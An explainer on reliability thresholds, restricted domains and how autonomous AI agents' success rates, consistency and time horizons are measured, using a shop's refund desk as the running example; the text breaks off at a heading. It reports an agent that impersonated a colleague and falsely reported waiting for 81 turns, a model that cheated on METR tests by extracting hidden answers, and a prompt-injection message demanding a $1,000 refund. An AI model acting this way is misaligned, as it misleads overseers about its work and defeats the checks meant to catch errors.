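# Reliability thresholds and restricted domains for autonomous AI agents

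## What are reliability thresholds and restricted domains?

A reliability threshold is the success rate that an AI agent must reach before its operator lets it act without a person checking first. A restricted domain is a class of tasks that the agent may not do, or may do only with a person's approval. Developers and the companies that buy agents use both to decide how much an agent does on its own, as do regulators in some fields.

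An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a browser, a command line or a payment service. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which picks each step after receiving the result of the previous one. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* does not count simple chatbots as agents because their model does not control how the work proceeds.

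Customer service is one of the handbook's main examples, and a refund desk illustrates the terms. Suppose an online clothes shop gives an agent access to its order records, its payment service and its customer files, which include the bank details used for refunds. The owner lets the agent look up orders alone from the first day. An employee approves each refund of up to $30 until the agent has proved reliable, after which the agent may pay these refunds alone. Larger refunds always need an employee, and the agent may never change a customer's bank details.

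### The terms at the refund desk

An unsupervised action is one that takes effect before anyone has reviewed it. Looking up an order is unsupervised. A $20 refund that an employee first sees in the next morning's log is also unsupervised, because the money has already been sent.

The success rate is the share of tasks of a stated kind that an agent completes correctly under stated conditions. To make the number meaningful, the shop has to specify the tasks, the conditions and what counts as correct. An agent with a 98% success rate over all refund requests can have a rate of only 70% on orders with a discount code. Defining "correctly" takes the most work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, splits the judgment into two steps. An evaluator records several measurements of a finished run, and a rule fixed in advance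 turns those measurements into a pass or a fail. The shop's rule might require the right amount, a valid return under its policy and a check of the customer's identity. Under that rule, an agent that pays the right amount to the right person without checking their identity fails, even though nobody lost money.

The rule for what counts as a success can greatly change an agent's measured reliability. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), from the software company Postman, tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked jobs in simulated business software. A run passed only if the agent left the records in the right state and reported the right result. On the longest chains, excluding those that no model passed, 77% of the failed runs had the records right and only the report wrong. Nearly all of these came from two of the nine simulated settings, so the share may not carry over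 to other work. At the refund desk, this would be an agent that pays the correct refund but tells the customer the wrong amount, and the shop has to decide whether that counts as a failure.

An oversight policy is a rule for deciding which of an agent's actions or results a person reviews. Chatrath and colleagues treat choosing one as an optimization problem. For a policy π, R(π) is the expected share of cases that come out right, C(π) is the expected cost, including reviewers' time, and Y is the required share of right cases. The organization picks the policy with the lowest C(π) among those with R(π) ≥ Y, freezes it, and tests it on cases not used to choose it.

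The paper tested this on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. On its own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To qualify at the same 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. So two agents with nearly the same success rate can need quite different amounts of supervision. According to the paper, the amount depends on whether the policy can identify an agent's wrong answers and send them to a person.

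But that 76% is the joint result of the agent and its reviewers. A shop that wants to stop reviewing small refunds needs to know how often the agent gets those refunds right on its own.

### What good performance opens, and what stays closed

The agent is not allowed to issue the $30 refund until its record is good enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this graduated autonomy, meaning autonomy that is "earned rather than granted by default". It recommends that developers use performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements, instead of setting the level of autonomy once.

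Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an organization could set minimum scores that an agent must reach before it leaves a sandboxed pilot for real use, much as an aircraft system needs certification before it enters service. They would set higher minimums for agents with more autonomy. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but "an unacceptable autonomous system". For example, if an agent that issues refunds gets ten in every hundred wrong, an employee who approves each refund will catch some of the bad ones, but without that approval all ten go out.

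Refunds are a fair place to demand proof. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on a simulated customer-service desk with refunds, bookings and cancellations, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation across all the models. The newest models broke the rules far less often than older ones. The test had only 26 tasks and relied on a language model to judge violations, so it ranks the kinds of error better than it predicts how often a real shop would see them. (The same researchers measure several things besides the success rate, such as whether an agent gives the same result twice.)

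The owner keeps bank details off limits to the agent however well it performs, partly because mistakes with them could cause larger losses. Say the shop gets 10,000 requests a month and the agent handles 99.9% correctly, which leaves ten errors. Ten wrong refunds under a $30 cap cost at most $300. At the same success rate, ten wrong changes of bank details could send ten customers' later refunds to strangers, and the shop might find out only when the customers complained.

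Fraud is another reason, because a success rate describes the requests in the test, and thieves don't send typical requests. OpenAI's handbook illustrates its safety checks with a customer message that tells the agent to ignore all its instructions and refund $1,000. Someone who finds a message that works can send it again, so a 99.9% success rate with ordinary customers gives little assurance against fraud. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their reliability measures.

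A restriction is often the sensible choice where the tolerable failure rate is too low to check. In principle, a very high reliability threshold could replace any restriction. Employees make mistakes with bank details too, and if the agent made fewer, the ban would cost the shop money and make its customers less safe. But an owner who would accept one wrong change in a million cannot observe a rate that low at a shop this size.

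Published advice does not always distinguish reliability thresholds from restricted domains. OpenAI recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. It says that canceling orders, authorizing large refunds and making payments should trigger human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". This has the form of a reliability threshold, because good performance would eventually lift the requirement, but OpenAI gives no number for it there. An owner following the advice would know that reviews of large refunds could eventually stop but would not know how reliable the agent had to be first.

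Either kind of limit also needs an enforcement mechanism. One example is a confirmation, in which the agent pauses to ask the user to approve a specific action. Another is an action classifier, a model that judges each proposed action and allows or blocks it.

### Capability thresholds work the other way round

AI developers' safety policies also use thresholds, but with nearly the opposite effect. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. METR (2025), a research organization that tests what AI models can do, compared the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found such thresholds in nine. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The wording keeps changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety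 rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its policy, the Preparedness Framework.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in the post *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which brings stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI, Astra can find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction, if it has suitable tools and access.

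A high score on a capability test is therefore a reason to restrict a system, while a high score on a reliability test is a reason to give it more freedom. With a capability threshold, the dangerous mistake is underestimating the model, and METR found that seven of the twelve policies include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. With a reliability threshold, the dangerous mistake is overestimating it. A single success in fifty attempts at a cyberattack may be alarming, while forty-nine successes in fifty refunds may not be good enough. One result also can't substitute for the other. The shop can't tell from Astra's cyber rating whether the model can work out a partial refund on a discounted coat.

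Some procedures combine features of reliability thresholds and restricted domains. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from sandboxed research to use by employees, and then to public use. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. As with a reliability threshold, a model advances on good evidence. But that evidence concerns the model's general behavior and the protections around it, so a shop would still have to measure for itself how reliably an agent handles refunds.

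### Why small error rates matter in long tasks

A return can involve many steps for the agent, such as reading the message, finding the customer and the order, checking the delivery date, reading the returns policy and working out the amount. If a task has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. The table gives the result for four values of p.

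| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete only about 36% of twenty-step tasks correctly. To complete 99% of them correctly, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, or make about one error in every 2,000 steps.

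The same formula implies that a small gain in per-step reliability can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out. Solving pⁿ = s for the number of steps gives n = ln s / ln p, where s is the required success rate for the whole task. At s = 50%, raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% extends the feasible task from about 69 steps to about 690. The feasible length also depends heavily on s. At s = 99%, the agent with 99.9% per-step reliability can manage only about ten steps.

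All of this assumes that errors are independent, and real errors rarely are. If an agent takes twenty steps and each step fails on 5% of orders, the share of orders it gets entirely right can be anywhere from 0 to 95%. It is 95% if the failures always fall on the same difficult orders, 36% if they are independent, and 0 if no two steps fail on the same order. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026), a position paper on software engineering, gives the same 36% figure but calls pⁿ an upper bound in practice, since errors are often correlated and can cascade. pⁿ isn't an upper bound in general, because errors that fall on the same orders raise the success rate above it.

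Wan and colleagues tested the formula directly by comparing each model's success rate on single jobs with its success rate on chains of those jobs. GPT-5.5 averaged 94.9% on single jobs, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7%. Across all 19 models, on the chains that at least some models could pass, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. The gap arose partly because a model that copes with the early jobs in a setting tends to cope with the later ones, and partly because the grading checked only the final job and the earlier jobs it depended on. Successful runs on these chains made a median of 14 tool calls for 20 nominal jobs, so agents evidently skipped some of the work. The experiment is good evidence against simply multiplying the success rates of individual steps, but weaker evidence that long tasks are safe.

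Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this could matter, using a small model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost for good. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. With a 25% chance of repair at each step, about six in ten do. The parameters are invented, but the model illustrates why an agent with a mediocre per-step success rate might still finish long tasks.

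It is unclear how often real agents repair their errors. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They also describe a separate log in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The study shows how repair can fail but not how often agents recover, because the 95 runs were all failures and would mostly miss errors that agents caught and fixed. A language model also did the annotation, rather than people.

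*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful null model that experiments have not confirmed as a law. In the survey's alternative account, runs tend to end up either fine or badly derailed, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. For the shop, this means counting finished returns, because success rates for individual steps could overstate or understate how many returns succeed. The few returns that go wrong may go wrong all the way from the first look-up to the payment.

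## How is an agent's reliability measured?

Developers usually report an agent's average success rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. That average doesn't show which tasks the agent fails or how serious the failures are. Suppose two agents each handle 80% of a store's returns correctly, and a fifth of the returns involve a discount code. Agent A gets every return with a discount code wrong and every other return right. Agent B gets one return in five wrong, with no pattern. The owner could let Agent A handle ordinary returns alone and send the discounted ones to an employee, but couldn't depend on Agent B for any kind of return. An average also counts a typo in a confirmation email and a refund sent to a stranger as one failure each.

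Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University divide reliability into four dimensions taken from aviation, nuclear power, car-making and industrial process control. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it still performs well when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can identify when it is likely to fail, and safety is how much harm its failures cause. Twelve metrics cover the four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

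Other researchers have since proposed additional measures. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, adds resistance to deliberate attacks. One benchmark it lists, AgentDojo, measures how often an agent still completes its task during an attack and how often the attacker succeeds. For agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes also measuring how well they recover from errors and how well people can govern them.

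### Consistency, pass@k and pass^k

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times and records the share of successful runs, p. With T tasks, the score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all of them:

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always passes it or always fails it, because the result never varies. It scores 0 if the agent passes half the time, and (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 if the agent passes four runs out of five. An agent that failed every task would therefore have perfect outcome consistency, so the metric is useful only alongside the success rate.

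Two other common measures also rely on repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. The table shows all these measures for the two agents, with each kind of return counted as a task.

| | Success rate | Outcome consistency | pass@5 | pass^5 |
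|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (always right on four kinds of return, always wrong on the fifth) | 80% | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B (right 80% of the time on every kind) | 80% | 0.36 | 99.97% | 33% |

Agent B looks almost perfect by pass@5. That measure is fair when someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, as a programmer can by using tests to reject faulty code. The shop's refunds go out on the first attempt, so pass^k is closer to what it needs. If five customers send in the same kind of return, Agent B will handle all five correctly only a third of the time.

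Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes the same kinds of action on each run, whether it takes them in the same order, and whether the cost stays similar. The order can matter even when every refund is right. An agent that sometimes checks a customer's identity before paying and sometimes afterwards is harder to audit, and it will fail in different ways. Varied approaches may be welcome in open-ended creative work, so the researchers suggest leaving consistency of approach out of the score for such tasks.

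### Robustness and predictability

Robustness is an agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its ordinary success rate, capped at 1. To change the conditions, testers introduce faults (such as a tool that times out), change formats (such as the way dates are written), or reword instructions (such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription"). If rewording lowers an agent's success rate from 80% to 72%, its score is 0.9. An agent that drops from 40% to 36% also scores 0.9, so a high score doesn't mean that an agent is good at the job.

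For predictability, the tester asks the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded. The Brier score compares that confidence, c, with the result, y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = 1 − (1/T) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The score here is 1 minus the average squared error. The usual version leaves out the subtraction, so lower is better. If an agent handles five refunds, gets four right and states 80% confidence in each, its squared error is 0.04 on each correct refund and 0.64 on the wrong one. The average is 0.16, so the score is 0.84. If the agent instead states 95% confidence in the correct refunds and 20% in the wrong one, it scores 0.99.

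The agent that always says 80% is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate, but its confidence doesn't help its owner find the bad refund. The other agent's owner could catch the error by sending every refund with a confidence below 50% to an employee. Rabanser and colleagues use the term discrimination for an agent's ability to give its successes higher confidence than its failures. They measure it separately from calibration, as the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. The selective review that Chatrath and colleagues tested depends on discrimination.

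### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does:

Safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

A language model reads the record of each run, looks for violations such as exposing personal data, and rates each as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1) severity. An agent that commits four low-severity violations in 100 tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same as an agent that commits one high-severity violation in 100 tasks (1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99).

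The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would conceal rare disasters, and instead treat any decline in safety as violating a hard constraint. For example, an agent that scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on the three dimensions has an average of 0.8. Adding a safety score of 0.99 would raise the average to about 0.85, even if the agent caused a disaster in one of every hundred tasks.

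The safety score still has the same problem. It treats a severe violation as only four times as bad as a trivial one, but the real difference at the shop could be a factor of a thousand, for example between a refund filed under the wrong category and bank details sent to a stranger. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes agent failures as often heavy-tailed, with most of them benign and a few catastrophic. An owner would do better to count severe violations separately, much as aviation authorities set a target specifically for catastrophic failures.

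### What fifteen models scored

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They tested the models on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench, the simulated service desk. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. The airline part of τ-bench originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24, so the Princeton group used the remaining 26.

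Each model attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set its temperature (how randomly it picks words) to zero, so differences between those runs had to come from other causes, such as rounding and server load. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the tools and their data.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose slightly, and much less than the success rate. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behavior easier, though they don't rule out other causes.

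Consistency was a weak point in every model. Models often failed when they repeated a task they had already solved. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem.

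Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well. Paraphrased requests caused more trouble, and some models were much more sensitive to them than others. Oddly, a model that can work around a failed payment service may still have trouble with a synonym. This is a problem for a shop, because customers often word the same request differently.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. A company that looked only at calibration could wrongly conclude that it can safely review only the tasks on which an agent reports low confidence.

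The safety results were the most encouraging, as most violations were of low or medium severity. But each model made only 130 attempts, over five runs of 26 tasks. If attempts were independent, a model that committed a severe violation once in a thousand attempts would have an 88% chance of committing none in 130.

The study has other limits, several of which the researchers point out. They tested only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) per benchmark, and another might produce a different profile. Running models at a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they are at the settings where they perform best. The choice of metrics and the equal weights are judgment calls. Errors in a benchmark also distort the results. Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks improved predictability for almost every model, because an agent that is confidently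 right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Five runs per task is also a small sample, so an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 on outcome consistency, although its true score is 0.

### Would a capable enough agent need separate reliability tests?

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the objection that agents will become reliable simply by becoming more capable. This is partly true of outcome consistency. An agent with an overall success rate of a cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)², because the average of squares is never less than the square of the average. At a success rate of 99%, consistency is at least 0.96, and repeated runs would reveal little more. So the paper goes too far when it calls all four dimensions "independent of raw capability".

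At a success rate of 80%, however, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 (Agent B) to 1 (Agent A). The Princeton group argues that a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a less capable one can be very reliable within a narrower range of work. This fits their finding that small models were often more consistent. The objection is weakest for safety, because a shop that knows its agent succeeds 99% of the time still doesn't know whether the failures are typos or stolen refunds.

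### Time horizons

An average success rate also conceals the effect of task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person needs, before an agent's success rate falls to 50% or 80%. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task of that length much faster, and the figure does not mean that it can work unattended for two hours.

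The suite has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR measures the task's length by paying professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times per task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve, in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those probabilities.

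In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" for the 50% horizon and 3 hours 6 minutes for the 80% horizon. Going from one success in two to four in five thus shortens the feasible task by a factor of five or more. The owner of the shop would want far better odds than four in five, and it is instructive to extend the same curve. If h₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the curve gives the probability of success P on a task of length t as

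ln(P / (1 − P)) = b (ln h₅₀ − ln t)

where b sets how steeply success falls with length. The left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, at P = 80% and ln 99, or about 4.60, at P = 99%, which is 3.31 times as much. The 99% horizon is therefore h₅₀ × (h₈₀ / h₅₀)^3.31. With 960 minutes for h₅₀ and 186 for h₈₀, it comes to about four minutes.

| Required success rate | Horizon on the same curve | Basis |
|---|---|---|
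| 50% | at least 16 hours | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | about 70 minutes or less | extrapolation |
| 99% | about 4 minutes or less | extrapolation |

The extrapolated values are upper limits because the 16-hour figure for the 50% horizon is a lower limit. If the true figure were 24 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon would be under two minutes.

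These extrapolations illustrate what the curve implies; nobody has measured a 99% horizon for this model. METR declines to report one because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. (If one task in fifty had a faulty answer key, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.) The real success rate also may not follow a logistic curve at the extremes. An agent might be almost flawless on anything under half an hour, or it might make careless errors in 2% of even the shortest tasks and have no 99% horizon at all. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow similarly to those at 50% and 80%, but that doesn't establish how long they are to begin with.

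A horizon also averages over tasks that differ in more than length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 was partly like Agent A and partly like Agent B. A company would want to hand over the tasks on which GPT-5 always succeeds, but it can't identify those tasks by their length.

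### How far to trust the horizons

The estimates for the strongest models are very uncertain, because evaluators can locate a model's limit only if their test suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its current suite had relatively few such tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". METR now warns that it cannot measure reliably above 16 hours.

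Horizon estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. There is therefore better evidence that horizons are growing fast than there is for the horizon of any particular model, but a reliability threshold depends on what one model can do now.

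Agents sometimes appear to succeed at a task because they cheated. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how the testers detected and treated cheating. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A grader that checked only the final output could have passed such a run. An employer would have the same problem with a customer-service agent that learned to satisfy a quality check without doing the work.

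Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses differences that METR itself lists: software scores every task, the agent doesn't interact with other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes, whereas sending a payment to the wrong person has immediate consequences. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

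METR has since widened its tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) had five tasks, one of which used a set of conceptual arguments. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations of public models. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

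Figures from real workplaces are scarcer, and the main ones come from a developer measuring its own agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes OpenAI's data as proof that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do at work. An 80% horizon of about three hours would suggest a success rate near 80% on tasks of that length, far above OpenAI's 46%. But OpenAI's agents are not the model that METR measured, and its tasks are different too, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the messiness of real work.

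OpenAI's breakdown by type of work is more useful than the overall average for deciding what an agent may do alone. Its agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A manager who based a single review policy on the average would check the monitoring too often and the code too little.

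## How high should the required success rate be, and how much testing shows it is met?

OpenAI advises reviewing large refunds until an agent has proved reliable, but doesn't give a required success rate. The shop owner can work one out by comparing what a review costs with what it saves.

### The break-even success rate

Let p be the share of large refunds that the agent gets right, L the loss from each error, k the cost of a review, and h the share of errors that the reviewer catches. If the agent acts alone, errors cost the shop (1 − p)L per refund on average. With review, the average cost is k + (1 − p)(1 − h)L, because the shop pays for every review and still bears the errors that the reviewer misses. Acting alone is cheaper when

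p > 1 − k / (hL)

Suppose a four-minute review costs $2, a wrong refund costs $500, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. The break-even success rate, above which review costs more than it saves, is then 1 − 2 / (0.8 × 500) = 99.5%. If a wrong refund costs only $30, the break-even rate falls to 91.7%, so a shop could sensibly let an agent pay small refunds without review long before large ones.

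A worse reviewer lowers the break-even rate because review prevents fewer errors, even though the agent is no safer. Researchers have measured a human catch rate of 13.6%, and at that rate the agent needs a success rate of 97% to break even. In 1,000 refunds, an agent with that success rate makes 30 errors, which cost $15,000 if it acts alone. The weak reviewer catches about four of them, and the total cost with review is $14,960. A reviewer who caught 80% would reduce the total to $5,000. An owner who gets a low break-even rate from the formula should therefore first check how well the reviewer catches errors.

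The formula leaves out some effects of review. Reviewers delay customers and sometimes reject good refunds, so a review costs more than k. They also record the agent's errors, so a shop that stops all reviews may not notice when p falls.

For a perfect reviewer (h = 1), the break-even rate is 1 − k/L. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this is the cheapest threshold when an agent decides case by case whether to act or ask a person, if the agent knows its probability of being right. They also tested eight models on that choice. Each model predicted a recorded human decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan, after it was told how accurate a simple rule was for similar cases. It then chose whether to act on its prediction or ask.

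Across the eight models, the stated accuracy at which a model asked half the time ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures come from a fitted line, and a value over 100% means the model would usually ask even with a note giving the accuracy as 100%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as asking raised its share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. When the model also reasoned at length first, the share reached 78.8%. None of the eight is among today's strongest models, but the spread is a good reason for an owner to set the threshold explicitly instead of leaving it to the agent.

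### Errors too costly to average

The break-even formula uses only the average loss. Suppose that in 10,000 refunds, one agent makes 50 errors of $500 each and another makes a single error of $25,000. Both lose $2.50 per refund, so the formula treats them alike, although the single large error could put a small shop out of business. An average from past errors will also be too low if the worst kind of error hasn't happened yet. If an error does harm that money can't compensate for, L has no sensible value and the decision shouldn't rest on the calculation.

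Chatrath and colleagues let an organization add a separate limit on severe losses. The organization can cap either the probability of a named event, such as a payment to a stranger, or the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst cases. At the 99% level, these are the worst 1% of cases.

The level at which CVaR is measured matters a great deal for a reliable agent. In the example, the worst 1% is 100 refunds, and both agents lose an average of $250 on them. CVaR does not distinguish them at this level because both succeed more than 99% of the time, so all their losses fall within the worst 1% and CVaR is 100 times the ordinary average. At the 99.9% level, the first agent loses $500 on each of its ten worst refunds, and the second loses $2,500 on each. A limit on CVaR therefore adds nothing to a limit on the average unless the tail it covers is narrower than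 the agent's error rate.

However, a narrower tail leaves less data. In a test of 375 cases, the worst 1% is only about four. Chatrath and colleagues require an upper confidence bound on the CVaR to fall below the limit. If there were too few severe cases to calculate a useful bound, they would report insufficient evidence and leave the limit unchanged. CVaR is optional in their method, and their main results use only the success rate.

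### How many test cases are enough

Suppose the owner requires a 99% success rate. An agent whose true rate is 99% gets n independent cases right in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. An agent below the threshold therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing a 299-case test without an error, so an error-free run supports the 99% rate at 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same number of cases for ruling out a 1% rate of harmful answers. The rule of three approximates this calculation: after n cases without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n.

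If the agent makes an error, the test has to be longer. The table gives the number of independent cases needed at 95% confidence.

| Required success rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.5% | 598 | about 950 | about 1,260 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

Short tests often reject agents that are good enough. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% exceeds the threshold but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without an error. Its chance of passing is 32% on the 473-case test, which allows one failure, and 39% on the 628-case test, which allows two. An owner who wants a good chance of approving an agent only slightly better than required needs a test much larger than the minimum.

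The owner also has to choose the test before seeing the results. Someone who plans for 299 cases, sees one error and carries on to 473 gives an agent with a true success rate of 99% two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. One solution is a confidence bound that remains valid whenever the tester stops, though it requires somewhat more cases. Under another rule, from *AgentAssay* (2026), an agent passes if the whole confidence interval is at or above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise undecided. In the paper's example, the verdict for an 85% threshold is still undecided after 50 trials because the interval extends down to 78.9%.

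Grading errors also weaken the result. If employees grade the 299 refunds and notice only 80% of errors, finding no errors supports a success rate of at least 98.75%, because they would see a 1.25% failure rate as 1%. If they notice only 13.6% of errors, that minimum falls below 93%.

Testing alone takes too long to rule out all but the rarest failures. To show that an agent makes a mistake in at most one in a million changes of bank details, the shop would need about three million changes without an error. That would take 25 years even if all 10,000 of its monthly requests were changes of bank details. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of at most one in a billion requests takes about three billion runs without a failure. It proposes proving most of a program's behavior correct and sampling only the rest. Language models are hard to prove correct,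 but the software around them is often easier. For example, if the payment service rejects every refund over $30, the owner doesn't need to test whether the agent ever pays more.

One well-targeted test can also replace many ordinary ones. Kaur considers a test that elicits harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Passing this test once is as strong evidence that a model is safe as about 4,400 harmless answers are that its harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why an owner who suspects trouble with discount codes should test discounted orders directly. Such a test can find a particular weakness, but it can't measure the success rate over ordinary requests, since not all of them have discount codes.

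A system that stops every single attempt in testing may still fail against a thief who tries repeatedly. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must pass four stages to complete a dangerous task and that failed all ten test attempts at each stage. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task stays at or below 1% for at least 169 further attempts, but for only ten if it keeps its progress. By analogy, the same test gives a shop more assurance if callers must start again after failing an identity check. The result assumes that no attempt has a better chance in real use than in the test, which may not hold if a thief learns from each refusal.

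### Repeated runs of one task are not new cases

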